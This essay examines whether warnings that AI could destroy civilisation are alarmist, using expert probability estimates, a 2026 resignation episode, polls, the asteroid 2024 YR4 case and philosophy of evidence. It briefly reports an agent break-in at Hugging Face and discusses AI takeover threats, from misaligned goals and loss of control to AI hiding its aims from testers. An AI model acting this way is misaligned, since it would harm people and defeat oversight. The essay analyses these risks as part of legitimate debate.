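# Is it alarmist to predict that AI could destroy civilisation? The standards for judging the forecast and the case against it

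## What is predicted, and who objects?

Some of the researchers who build and study artificial intelligence think it has a real chance of killing everyone or ending human control over the future. Others in the field, and many outside it, call that alarmism. The worry is old. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, mass-produced workers rebel and wipe out humanity, as the science writer Philip Ball recalled in Prospect. Stephen Hawking often raised the concern, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about it, *Superintelligence* (2014). It reached a larger audience in September 2026. Within days, a resignation post by a 27-year-old researcher had drawn more than 100 million views, and pollsters were asking Americans about human extinction.

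People who think the risk is substantial (warners, for short) and people who think it is very small or badly conceived (sceptics) often use the word "doom" for predictions that differ a good deal in strength.

### What the predictions claim

The mildest prediction is that AI *could* destroy civilisation, with no claim about the odds. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, issued in 2023. Its signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his part in developing the technology, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The statement gave no probability or date. David Moschella, a fellow at ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, still objected in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*,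 so the dispute over whether such warnings are alarmist is at least as old as the statement.

Saying that AI *probably will* destroy civilisation means putting the odds above 50%. Most of the famous people who warn about AI put them well below that, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a different sort of claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, and because the claim is conditional, near-certainty about it is compatible with almost any forecast. Someone who accepts it completely but sees only an even chance that anyone builds superintelligence would put the overall odds of catastrophe by this route at about 50%, while someone who expects a worldwide ban to hold would put them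 close to zero.

Adding a deadline makes the claim stronger, sometimes much stronger, because anyone who gives a 10% chance of AI destroying civilisation in the next ten years must give at least 10% for the century. It also opens the claim to a separate objection, that the danger is real but the timing is wrong.

People who warn about AI also have different outcomes in mind. An **existential catastrophe** is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions would not count if the survivors rebuilt. Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, gives the example of a rogue AI that seizes the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locks the engineers out. That would not count either, because although it would be pretty catastrophic, people would probably find a way to get the grid back.

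Loss of control is a middle case, because people might survive it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, distinguishes it from mass death. He expects that if anyone builds superintelligence without sturdier methods of alignment, humans will permanently lose control of it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as saying that if this happens, "most people could die". Both outcomes are existential catastrophes, even though loss of control need not kill anyone.

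### Three terms

**Superintelligence** means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The boundary is vague, and writers often confuse it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine about as good as an ordinary person at any cognitive task. OpenAI told reporters in the week before the September resignation that its newest model already amounted to AGI, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. But most people who warn about AI fear the step beyond AGI, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster than people can follow.

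**Misalignment** means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. It requires no malice. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* retells Bostrom's illustration, in which the owners of a superintelligent machine ask it for as many paper clips as possible. The machine turns the Earth, and then a growing share of space, into paper clip factories, killing people because they are in the way. Misuse is a separate route to disaster, in which someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm, such as a plague or a crippling cyberattack.

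**p(doom)** is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as insiders' shorthand, and people often give a figure without a date or an exact definition, which causes confusion. In April 2025, for example, Hinton put the chance of AI taking over at 10% to 20% (Nolan, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). By September 2026 Axios was giving the same range as his estimate for human extinction. A takeover need not kill everyone, so a person could sensibly accept the figure for one outcome and reject it for the other. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was vaguer still, giving a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

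### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years training new models there and at OpenAI, its main rival. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In that last statement he was reporting what his colleagues believe is possible. He came closer to a forecast of his own in the *Wall Street Journal*, though it concerned control rather than extinction. He said the industry was on course for some of the more aggressive scenarios, in which the situation might already be out of control by the end of 2027.

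In the rest of the thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon discussed why people who believe this keep building AI. He thought many people at OpenAI had never really absorbed the danger. Those at Anthropic, in his view, understood it well but expected nobody else to behave responsibly, so they concluded that they had better build the technology first. He was fairly hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down after the summer's warning shots, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He did not describe how the killing would happen, and later conceded that specific scenarios were "very difficult to convey".

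Coxon was leaving Anthropic, but Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, said that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees were more concerned.

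Hubinger's claim is more exact than Coxon's because he specifies the outcome (everyone dead), a period (ten years) and a minimum probability (10%). It is also narrower than much of the coverage implied. The BBC's report, which Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted, noted that he called the risk from existing models low but feared what they might soon become. Someone who says "above 10%" may well think survival is far more likely than not.

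The next evening Victoria Derbyshire, a presenter of the BBC programme *Newsnight*, asked Hinton about the figure. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* He added that going as low as 1% would be "very foolish", though nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate. He also said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). A week later he briefed senators at the US Capitol. His explanation of how AI could end humanity involves no malicious actor. An AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", he said, according to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. A subgoal is a step that the system adopts on the way to the goal people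 set it.

Whether Hinton is predicting anything is debatable. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that month that Hinton's number was not based on science or research. Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview, which DoNews covered in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*, that he was not making a prediction. He said he wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, much as one would warn a passenger that a car had a 10% chance of rolling over. That fits poorly with his remark on *Newsnight*, because calling 1% foolish is a claim about the odds, however rough.

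### The public reaction

Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, counted more than 150 million views of Coxon's post by 10 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, doubts that the argument explains the difference. Hinton had said much the same on leaving Google in 2023, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for slowing development. By September, though, most Americans had turned against data centres, so a warning about AI reached an audience already annoyed with the industry. The view count is not evidence for or against the warning because, as Lichtenberg also points out, repeated exposure alone can spread true warnings as readily as false ones.

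Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already pressing for a ban on superintelligence. Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty.

The most quoted poll result, in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), comes from a survey for *Politico* of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks the 63% down into 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. The headline figure therefore combines very different beliefs, and those who expect the worst are the smallest of the three groups.

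The episode's effect on public opinion is unclear. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, three months before the episode. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. The wording differs too much from *Politico*'s for a direct comparison. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Much of the public alarm is therefore about misuse, while Coxon and Hubinger were writing mainly about loss of control.

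### Who holds what

Yudkowsky, Soares and Yampolskiy are at the pessimistic end of the range of forecasts. All three are nearly certain of disaster, although for Yudkowsky and Soares that certainty is conditional on somebody building superintelligence.

A larger and better-known group gives odds between 5% and 30%. It includes Hubinger, Hinton, Amodei and Elon Musk, whose figure is around 20%. Several of them run or have worked for the companies building the technology, so critics immediately charged that such warnings are marketing. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, told the BBC that some of it could be "PR and marketing", GDN Online reported, though she also said the posts had shocked her.

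The AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the sceptics who think the risk is tiny, calls any figure a wild guess but rates doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Moschella wrote in 2023 that machines would not surpass human intelligence for a very long time, if ever. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, but that AI will probably cause plenty of lesser harm.

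Other sceptics object to how the question is framed and do not argue over the probability. Ball considers this the real counter-argument, and says the industry has had years to set the terms of debate. Talking Points Memo similarly objects to people putting probabilities on things they have no means of estimating. It calls extinction a "wildly unhelpful prism" for thinking about AI, though it allows in the same sentence that extinction may be "a very real risk".

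Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, makes a more practical objection. He argues that regulation built around "a future fantasy" draws attention away from the companies that hold power now and from the hard work of governing the technology already in use. Someone could accept this argument and still put p(doom) at 10%.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. He thinks Coxon is "exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon", but in the same passage he calls the account disconcerting and plausible.

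## When does a warning count as alarmist?

Alarmism ordinarily means excessive or exaggerated alarm. Both adjectives imply that a warning has exceeded some standard, but people who use the word seldom explain which one. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a sceptical essay in Persuasion, is typical. Within a few paragraphs it argues that the fear of an AI takeover is "not supported by any realistic understanding of the technology", calls it a "terrifying fantasy", and adds that it is counterproductive because it could drown out more sober debate. These are different complaints, and one could be true of a warning even if the others were not.

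### Five complaints in one word

Someone who calls a warning alarmist might mean any of these:

- The warning is false.
- The evidence does not support it.
- The warner has put it more strongly than he or she believes.
- The warner wants to frighten people.
- The warning does harm.

Only the complaint about evidence, if correct, makes a warning alarmist. The other four can be serious, but they are separate faults, and being false may not be a fault at all. For example, a doctor who sends a patient with chest pain for tests is not alarmist if the cause turns out to be indigestion.

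Saying more than you believe is dishonest. Dishonesty of this kind often accompanies alarmism, but either can occur without the other. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of a flood. An official who privately thinks the chance is 2% and announces 10% to get attention is lying, but the warning isn't alarmist because the evidence supports it. If another official believes the chance is 90% and says so, the warning is honest but alarmist, because the figure is far higher than the evidence supports.

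This matters for AI because the most pessimistic warners stress their sincerity. Yudkowsky and Soares write of their book's thesis, "We do not mean that as hyperbole," a line that Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes against them. Soares argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that people who fear extinction but talk publicly about job losses are not being honest, and that listeners notice. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist". If the two men mean what they write, they are not exaggerating for effect, though it is still an open question whether the evidence supports what they believe.

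Wanting to frighten people isn't alarmist in itself, since fear is a sensible response to some dangers. A warner's motives can be a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but they don't change what it supports, and neither does any harm the warning causes. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, endorses the software engineer Bryan Cantrill's complaint that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread fear as Hubinger did. That may be right, but a warning can be true even if it does harm, as when someone shouts "fire" in a burning theatre and causes a crush at the exits.

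**Alarmism** is warning of a danger more strongly than the evidence available at the time supports. The strength of a warning depends on the stated odds, how bad the harm would be, how soon it would come, how sure the warner sounds and how drastic a response the warner demands. Someone who gets the odds right can still be alarmist by predicting the harm sooner than the evidence supports.

Two details of the definition affect how it applies to AI. First, evidence usually supports a range of probabilities, not a single number. If anything from 1% to 20% is reasonable, then someone who says 2% and someone who says 15% differ by a factor of about seven, but neither is alarmist. Someone who says 99% is alarmist, and so is someone who says 15% and insists that no sensible person could go lower. Second, some evidence is available only to insiders. An employee who has seen unpublished test results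 may give a warranted warning that outsiders cannot check.

### False alarms and lucky guesses

A **false alarm** is a warning of a harm that does not come. Whether a warning was a false alarm depends on what happened afterwards, and whether it was alarmist depends on what people could have known beforehand. That gives four combinations. Suppose the best calculations give an asteroid a 3% chance of hitting the Earth:

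| | The harm comes (the asteroid hits) | The harm does not come (it misses) |
|---|---|---|
| **Warranted:** "There is a 3% chance that it will hit" | A sound warning | A false alarm, but a reasonable one |
| **Unwarranted:** "It will certainly hit" | An alarmist who was right by luck | An alarmist false alarm |

If a forecaster warns only of disasters that each have a 3% chance of happening, and gets that chance exactly right every time, about 97 in 100 of those disasters will not happen. Most warnings of unlikely disasters should therefore turn out to be false alarms. A forecaster who has never raised a false alarm has probably not mentioned some dangers that deserved it.

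A poorly founded warning can also come true. If the asteroid hit, a man who had said it certainly would because he dreamed it would look vindicated, and astronomers who had put the chance at 3% might look foolish. But the astronomers would still have judged the evidence better. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, and judging by outcomes is especially unhelpful for human extinction, because nobody would be around to record that the warning had come true.

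### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers faced a real version of this case in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and by 27 January the calculated chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers set up on the UN's recommendation, issued its first formal impact warning.

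That notice, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the chance of impact at 1.3%, and also expressed this as "almost a 99% probability" that the asteroid would pass safely. The network estimated the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 metres and warned that an impact could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. It listed the places at risk, in a band from the eastern Pacific to South Asia. It also told governments that telescopes could follow the asteroid until early April and then not again until 2028. By April, it said, the odds might rise to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely drop back below 1%.

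The estimated odds that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose at first. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives 3.1% on 18 February, the highest figure the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations then cut the odds to 1.5% on 19 February and 0.28% the next day. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear on 24 February, with the odds down to 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000. The European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8% and ended at 0.001%, according to its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

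Competent astronomers expect to see the odds rise and then collapse, even though the pattern looks like a scare that got out of hand. They knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere along a strip of possible positions on the day. The chance of impact was roughly the share of that strip that the Earth covered. If every position were equally likely, a strip about 77 Earths long would give 1.3%, and one about 32 Earths long would give 3.1%. Each night's observations shortened the strip. While the Earth was still inside it, it covered a growing share, so the odds rose although the asteroid had not changed course. Once the strip had shrunk enough to leave the Earth outside, the odds fell to almost nothing. ESA describes this as a well-understood pattern.

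The warning about asteroid 2024 YR4 was therefore a false alarm, but it was not alarmist. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) calls the asteroid the most significant impact threat in almost two decades, but astronomers never predicted a hit. Michigan Public's *The odds of a 'city-killer' asteroid hitting Earth have fallen to zero* (2025) notes that they had called a miss the most likely outcome.

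Good procedure helped as well as good physics. The network had agreed years earlier to issue a warning for any object wider than about ten metres whose odds of impact passed 1%, so nobody had to decide at the time whether this one deserved publicity. Three centres calculated the orbit and compared their results. According to the minutes of IAWN's *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025), members also agreed on 4 February to send the next formal notice if the odds rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or were still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view. The reaction was also proportionate, as a sister group that plans space missions judged it too early to start preparing one.

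People who warn about AI can't copy all of the astronomers' methods. They have no equation that turns observations into odds, and no reason to expect that a few more observations will settle the matter. But they can give the chance of survival alongside the chance of disaster, say which findings would raise or lower their estimate, and withdraw the warning as publicly as they gave it if those findings are reassuring.

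### Complacency

**Complacency**, the opposite of alarmism, is treating a danger as smaller than the evidence available at the time supports. Someone who declared on 18 February 2025 that the asteroid 2024 YR4 could not possibly hit the Earth was complacent, even though they were right that it would not. Sincerity doesn't excuse complacency any more than it excuses alarmism. Wanting to reassure people is not a fault, provided that the evidence is reassuring.

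The word "treating" covers what people do as well as what they say. A company head who put the risk of catastrophe at 15% but took no precautions would be complacent, even if their interviews were frightening.

Sceptics sometimes write as though only warners needed evidence. "Nobody has shown that this will happen" is a modest statement, but "this will not happen" is a forecast, and it needs support like any other. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of getting such forecasts wrong repeatedly. In Alexander's telling, Pinker has found it implausible since 2019, at each new generation of the GPT models, that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. One mistaken forecast would not make Pinker complacent, because it might have been reasonable when he made it. A series of mistakes that all go the same way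 is more damaging, since each one was evidence that he should have taken into account in the next. (The same is true of a warner who keeps having to postpone the end of the world.)

### Four wordings

The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, the mildest of the well-known warnings, asked only that the risk from AI be given priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. To avoid being alarmist, that request needs evidence that the risk is more than negligible and that people can reduce it. It does not need evidence that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and because the loss would be total, odds far below 10% might be enough. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) makes a stronger claim. It describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which would need evidence that the two dangers are of similar size. The signatories signed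 the statement, not the headline. The statement meets the standard easily partly because it commits them to so little that someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it.

Hubinger makes a much stronger claim. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The headline is ambiguous, because the chance that AI *could* kill everyone is greater than the chance that it *will*. Gold takes Hubinger to mean that it will, which is the natural reading. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* adds that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's official estimate. Since he thinks today's models pose little risk, nearly all of his 10% must come from systems that nobody has built yet. If such systems have a 50% chance of arriving within the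 decade, the chance that they then kill everyone before it ends must be above 20%; if they have only a 25% chance of arriving, it must be above 40%. For Hubinger's forecast to pass, the evidence must make some such pair of numbers reasonable.

Gold objects to giving any number at all. He argues that non-technical people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. He is right that the figure looks more solid than it is. Hubinger's 10% takes the same form as the astronomers' 1.3%, but only the astronomers' figure came from orbital calculations. However, this argument against false precision applies equally to low estimates, such as 0.01%. Hubinger can fairly be expected to make clear that the figure is a judgement, as he does with "I personally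 think", and to show how he reached it.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out some conditions that the book includes. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the book's thesis, which covers superintelligence that any group builds "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". It does not cover a machine built by much better-understood methods. Critics sometimes drop the "if" as well. Reason's reviewer writes that Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligent machines are inevitable. They do expect somebody to build one eventually, but they are campaigning for a halt, which would be pointless if they thought nothing could prevent that.

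The claim after the "if" is that everyone, everywhere on Earth, "will die", with no hedge. To pass, the book needs evidence for near certainty, and Kraus identifies three questions on which that depends: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what people will do before the first superhuman system exists. Suppose disaster requires a bad answer to all three, and each bad answer has a 90% chance given the ones before it. The overall chance of disaster is then 73%, which is terrifying but short of near certainty. To reach 95%, each would need a chance of more than 98%. Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of multiplication, and named it the "multiple stage fallacy". *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay defending the book, accuses a critic of committing it by splitting the danger into five stages. The arithmetic doesn't establish the chance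 at each stage, but it shows that the thesis leaves little room for doubt at any of them.

The essay also argues that the thesis is only the claim itself, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. One commenter replied that people who buy a book with that title can reasonably expect it to explain why disaster is almost certain. I think the commenter has the better argument if the title is judged as a plain assertion, since someone who announces that an asteroid will hit has told people to expect a hit. The essay's other defence is stronger. It says that Yudkowsky and Soares are so pessimistic because they have spent years looking for solutions and found none, and that a short book for the general public could not contain all of that work. The work might justify their confidence, but it gives little support to readers who haven't seen it, and the essay concedes that a non-expert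 who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is making an error.

Yudkowsky has also made a stronger claim than the book's. According to Kraus, he told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Unlike the book's claim, this prediction isn't conditional on someone building such a machine, so it also needs evidence that somebody will almost certainly build one in Roose's lifetime. Kraus calls this sort of confidence premature, but adds that it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

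In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", with Bostrom's paper-clip machine as his leading example. Evidence that most of the scenarios are absurd would support that claim, but it wouldn't be enough to dismiss the danger as a whole, because many small risks can add up to a large one. Fifty mutually exclusive scenarios with a 0.2% chance each add up to 10%, which is Hubinger's figure. To dismiss the total, Pinker would need a reason to reject the scenarios as a group, such as good evidence that AI will never become capable enough to carry any of them out. "Preposterous" is also much stronger than "unlikely". The astronomers thought a 1.3% chance was worth a formal warning to the world's governments, so Pinker's claim implies odds far below that.

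## How much evidence does a warning of catastrophe need?

People who agree on what alarmism means can still disagree about whether a particular warning is alarmist, because they expect different amounts of evidence. Some hold predictions of catastrophe to a higher standard than other claims because catastrophe is such a strange thing to predict. Others would accept less evidence as the possible loss grows, because waiting for proof could be fatal.

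### The case for a high bar

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the most familiar argument, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is sound if "extraordinary" means improbable at the outset, as Bayes' rule shows. The rule multiplies the odds before the evidence came in by how many times likelier that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If someone starts by giving AI a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying civilisation, the evidence must be about 111 times likelier if the claim is true to bring them to 10%, and about 19,000 times likelier to bring them to 95%. So this person needs extraordinary evidence to be nearly certain, but far weaker evidence to reach a figure like Hubinger's 10%.

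The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence doesn't help us choose a starting probability. Some sceptics start at zero because humanity has never gone extinct, but no later evidence could raise an estimate of exactly zero. Living people could also only ever find a record without human extinction, since nobody would survive to record one. And the claim that humans will keep control of machines far cleverer than themselves is not an ordinary one either, because nobody has seen that happen.

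Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants forecasts of AI catastrophe to be testable. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that a danger zone was near, and complains that the main answer he gets is "You can't prove it won't happen!" If so, he is right to be unimpressed, because the same answer could be given about any imaginable disaster.

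Andreessen's demand is only partly reasonable, because nobody can test a prediction of human extinction by waiting to see. Engineers assess the risk of a meltdown in a new reactor without causing one, by testing the pumps and valves and working out what would follow if those failed. Researchers can likewise test whether today's AI systems pursue aims nobody gave them, whether they hide this from testers, and whether training corrects this behaviour. Andreessen is right to press people who warn about AI to say which results would reassure them.

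Andreessen's own claims need a testable hypothesis too. He writes that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", but the dispute is about whether that will stay true. SiliconANGLE (2023) also quotes his forecast that AI may cause the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time.

Better tests would help settle the dispute over AI risk, but perhaps not soon. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they differ over how fast new capabilities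 will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could in principle settle both questions, but much of it won't exist until more capable systems do.

Other critics, such as Gold and Talking Points Memo, object to putting any number on the risk, but that objection applies to reassuring figures as well as frightening ones. A government deciding whether to restrict a new system must still judge the risk, because doing nothing is also a decision, and it makes sense only if the risk is small enough to bear. Refusing to state a probability just makes that judgement harder for others to check.

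### Letting the stakes set the bar

The economist Tyler Cowen puts the burden of proof on people who think AI will destroy mankind. They "need to make a more convincing case", according to the summary of his views in his *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023).

There is no general rule about who carries the burden of proof. A criminal court demands proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. A civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, because the two errors are closer to equally bad. Philosophers call the idea behind these standards **inductive risk**, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, weighed by the harm each error would do.

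Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and the strength required depends on "how serious a mistake would be". An inspector should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison, but can check a batch of belt buckles less carefully because a faulty buckle does little harm. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves the question in that form.

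In the cases of the drug and the bomb, the reassuring claim needs strong evidence. Under Rudner's argument, declaring an AI system safe likewise requires stronger evidence, but the argument doesn't justify declaring a system deadly on thin evidence.

One objection is that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let politicians decide what to do. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of 10% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 10%, so scientists still have to accept a hypothesis. This reply is clever but proves rather little, because even if values affect when a scientist stops checking a number, it doesn't follow that high stakes should raise the number. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele thinks philosophers were right to criticise Rudner's argument, but that his conclusion holds for scientists who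 advise governments, because in practice they can't avoid value judgements.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas uses research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, to show where those judgements come in. In a 1978 study, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave dioxin to groups of about 50 female rats for two years and then checked their livers for tumours. Pathologists have since re-examined the same slides twice and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 a panel of seven, which a contractor had assembled at the paper industry's request, could not agree and resorted to majority votes. Treating every borderline growth as harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, which may harm the public, while treating every one as cancer will tend to exaggerate the danger, which may harm industry. Pathologists have to classify these growths one way or the other,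 and Douglas argues that they should consider both errors when they do.

The rat experiment also shows how "no evidence of harm" can mislead. At the lowest dose, the animals did not have significantly more cancer than rats given no dioxin. But if that dose had caused cancer in one extra rat in every 100, a group of 50 would have had half an extra case on average, too few to distinguish from chance. The same 1% increase in a population of millions would be a disaster. A clean result, including one from a safety test on an AI system, is reassuring only if the test could have found the problem.

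Douglas also limits the argument. "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is still bad reasoning, in science or anywhere else, and so is "X would be terrible, therefore X is likely". High stakes can justify acting on weaker evidence, but they don't make that evidence stronger.

### Jonas and the precautionary principle

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas went further. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that the power of modern technology had outgrown people's ability to foresee its effects. He concluded that nobody may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). When forecasts conflict, he wrote, people should "give ear to those that warn catastrophe" (quoted in Bertrand, *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, 2019). Jonas called this approach the "heuristics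 of fear".

Jonas wrote that the purpose of a prophecy of doom is to stop it coming true, so it would be "the height of injustice later to deride the 'alarmists'" because things had turned out all right. The editorial note to his *The Heuristics of Fear* describes him as hoping to be a Cassandra in reverse, whose warnings people would believe and act on, and so prove him wrong. He had a point, because a warning that works can look like a false alarm afterwards. But his argument also gives every failed prophet an excuse. To claim credit for preventing a disaster, someone needs to have said beforehand what would happen if people did nothing, and then to show that what people did made a difference.

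Jonas's rule is too generous as a way of choosing between forecasts. Taken literally, it has no minimum standard of evidence, so a crank's forecast would outrank a careful optimist's if it were dire enough. The rule also fails when there is a prophecy of doom on each side. If one person predicts that AI will wipe out humanity and another predicts a plague that only AI could stop, the rule favours both forecasts.

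Some of Jonas's readers have also worried about his politics, because he raised the possibility that only a tyranny or a "noble lie" could halt an ecological crisis. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, defends him by reading those passages as further warnings, intended to make people change voluntarily while they still can. Jonas may have meant this, but a noble lie that exaggerated the danger would be alarmist.

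Governments have adopted a milder rule, the **precautionary principle**. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The European Commission added in 2000 that there must be "reasonable grounds for concern". This version is hard to object to because it rules out only one bad reason for delay. Stronger versions require whoever proposes a new technology to prove it safe, which nobody can do completely.

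The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2005 that precautions carry risks too. For example, after the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power plants, which supplied about 23% of its electricity. Closing them would remove the danger of a meltdown, but it would also give up power generated without emitting carbon dioxide. The strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, would have forbidden both keeping the plants and closing them. A halt to AI would also harm people if it delayed new medicines. Sunstein's objection defeats the idea that caution is always the safe default, though it doesn't show that the risks on each side are equal. He still supported a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes.

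### The cost-loss rule

One way to meet Sunstein's objection is to put the risk and the precaution into the same calculation. The simplest way to do this is the cost-loss rule, which is used in weather forecasting. In this rule, a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk.

1. If nobody acts, the expected loss is p × L.
2. If somebody acts, they pay C for certain, and an expected loss of p × (1 − r) × L remains.
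3. Acting is better if C + p × (1 − r) × L is less than p × L. This simplifies to **p × r × L > C**.

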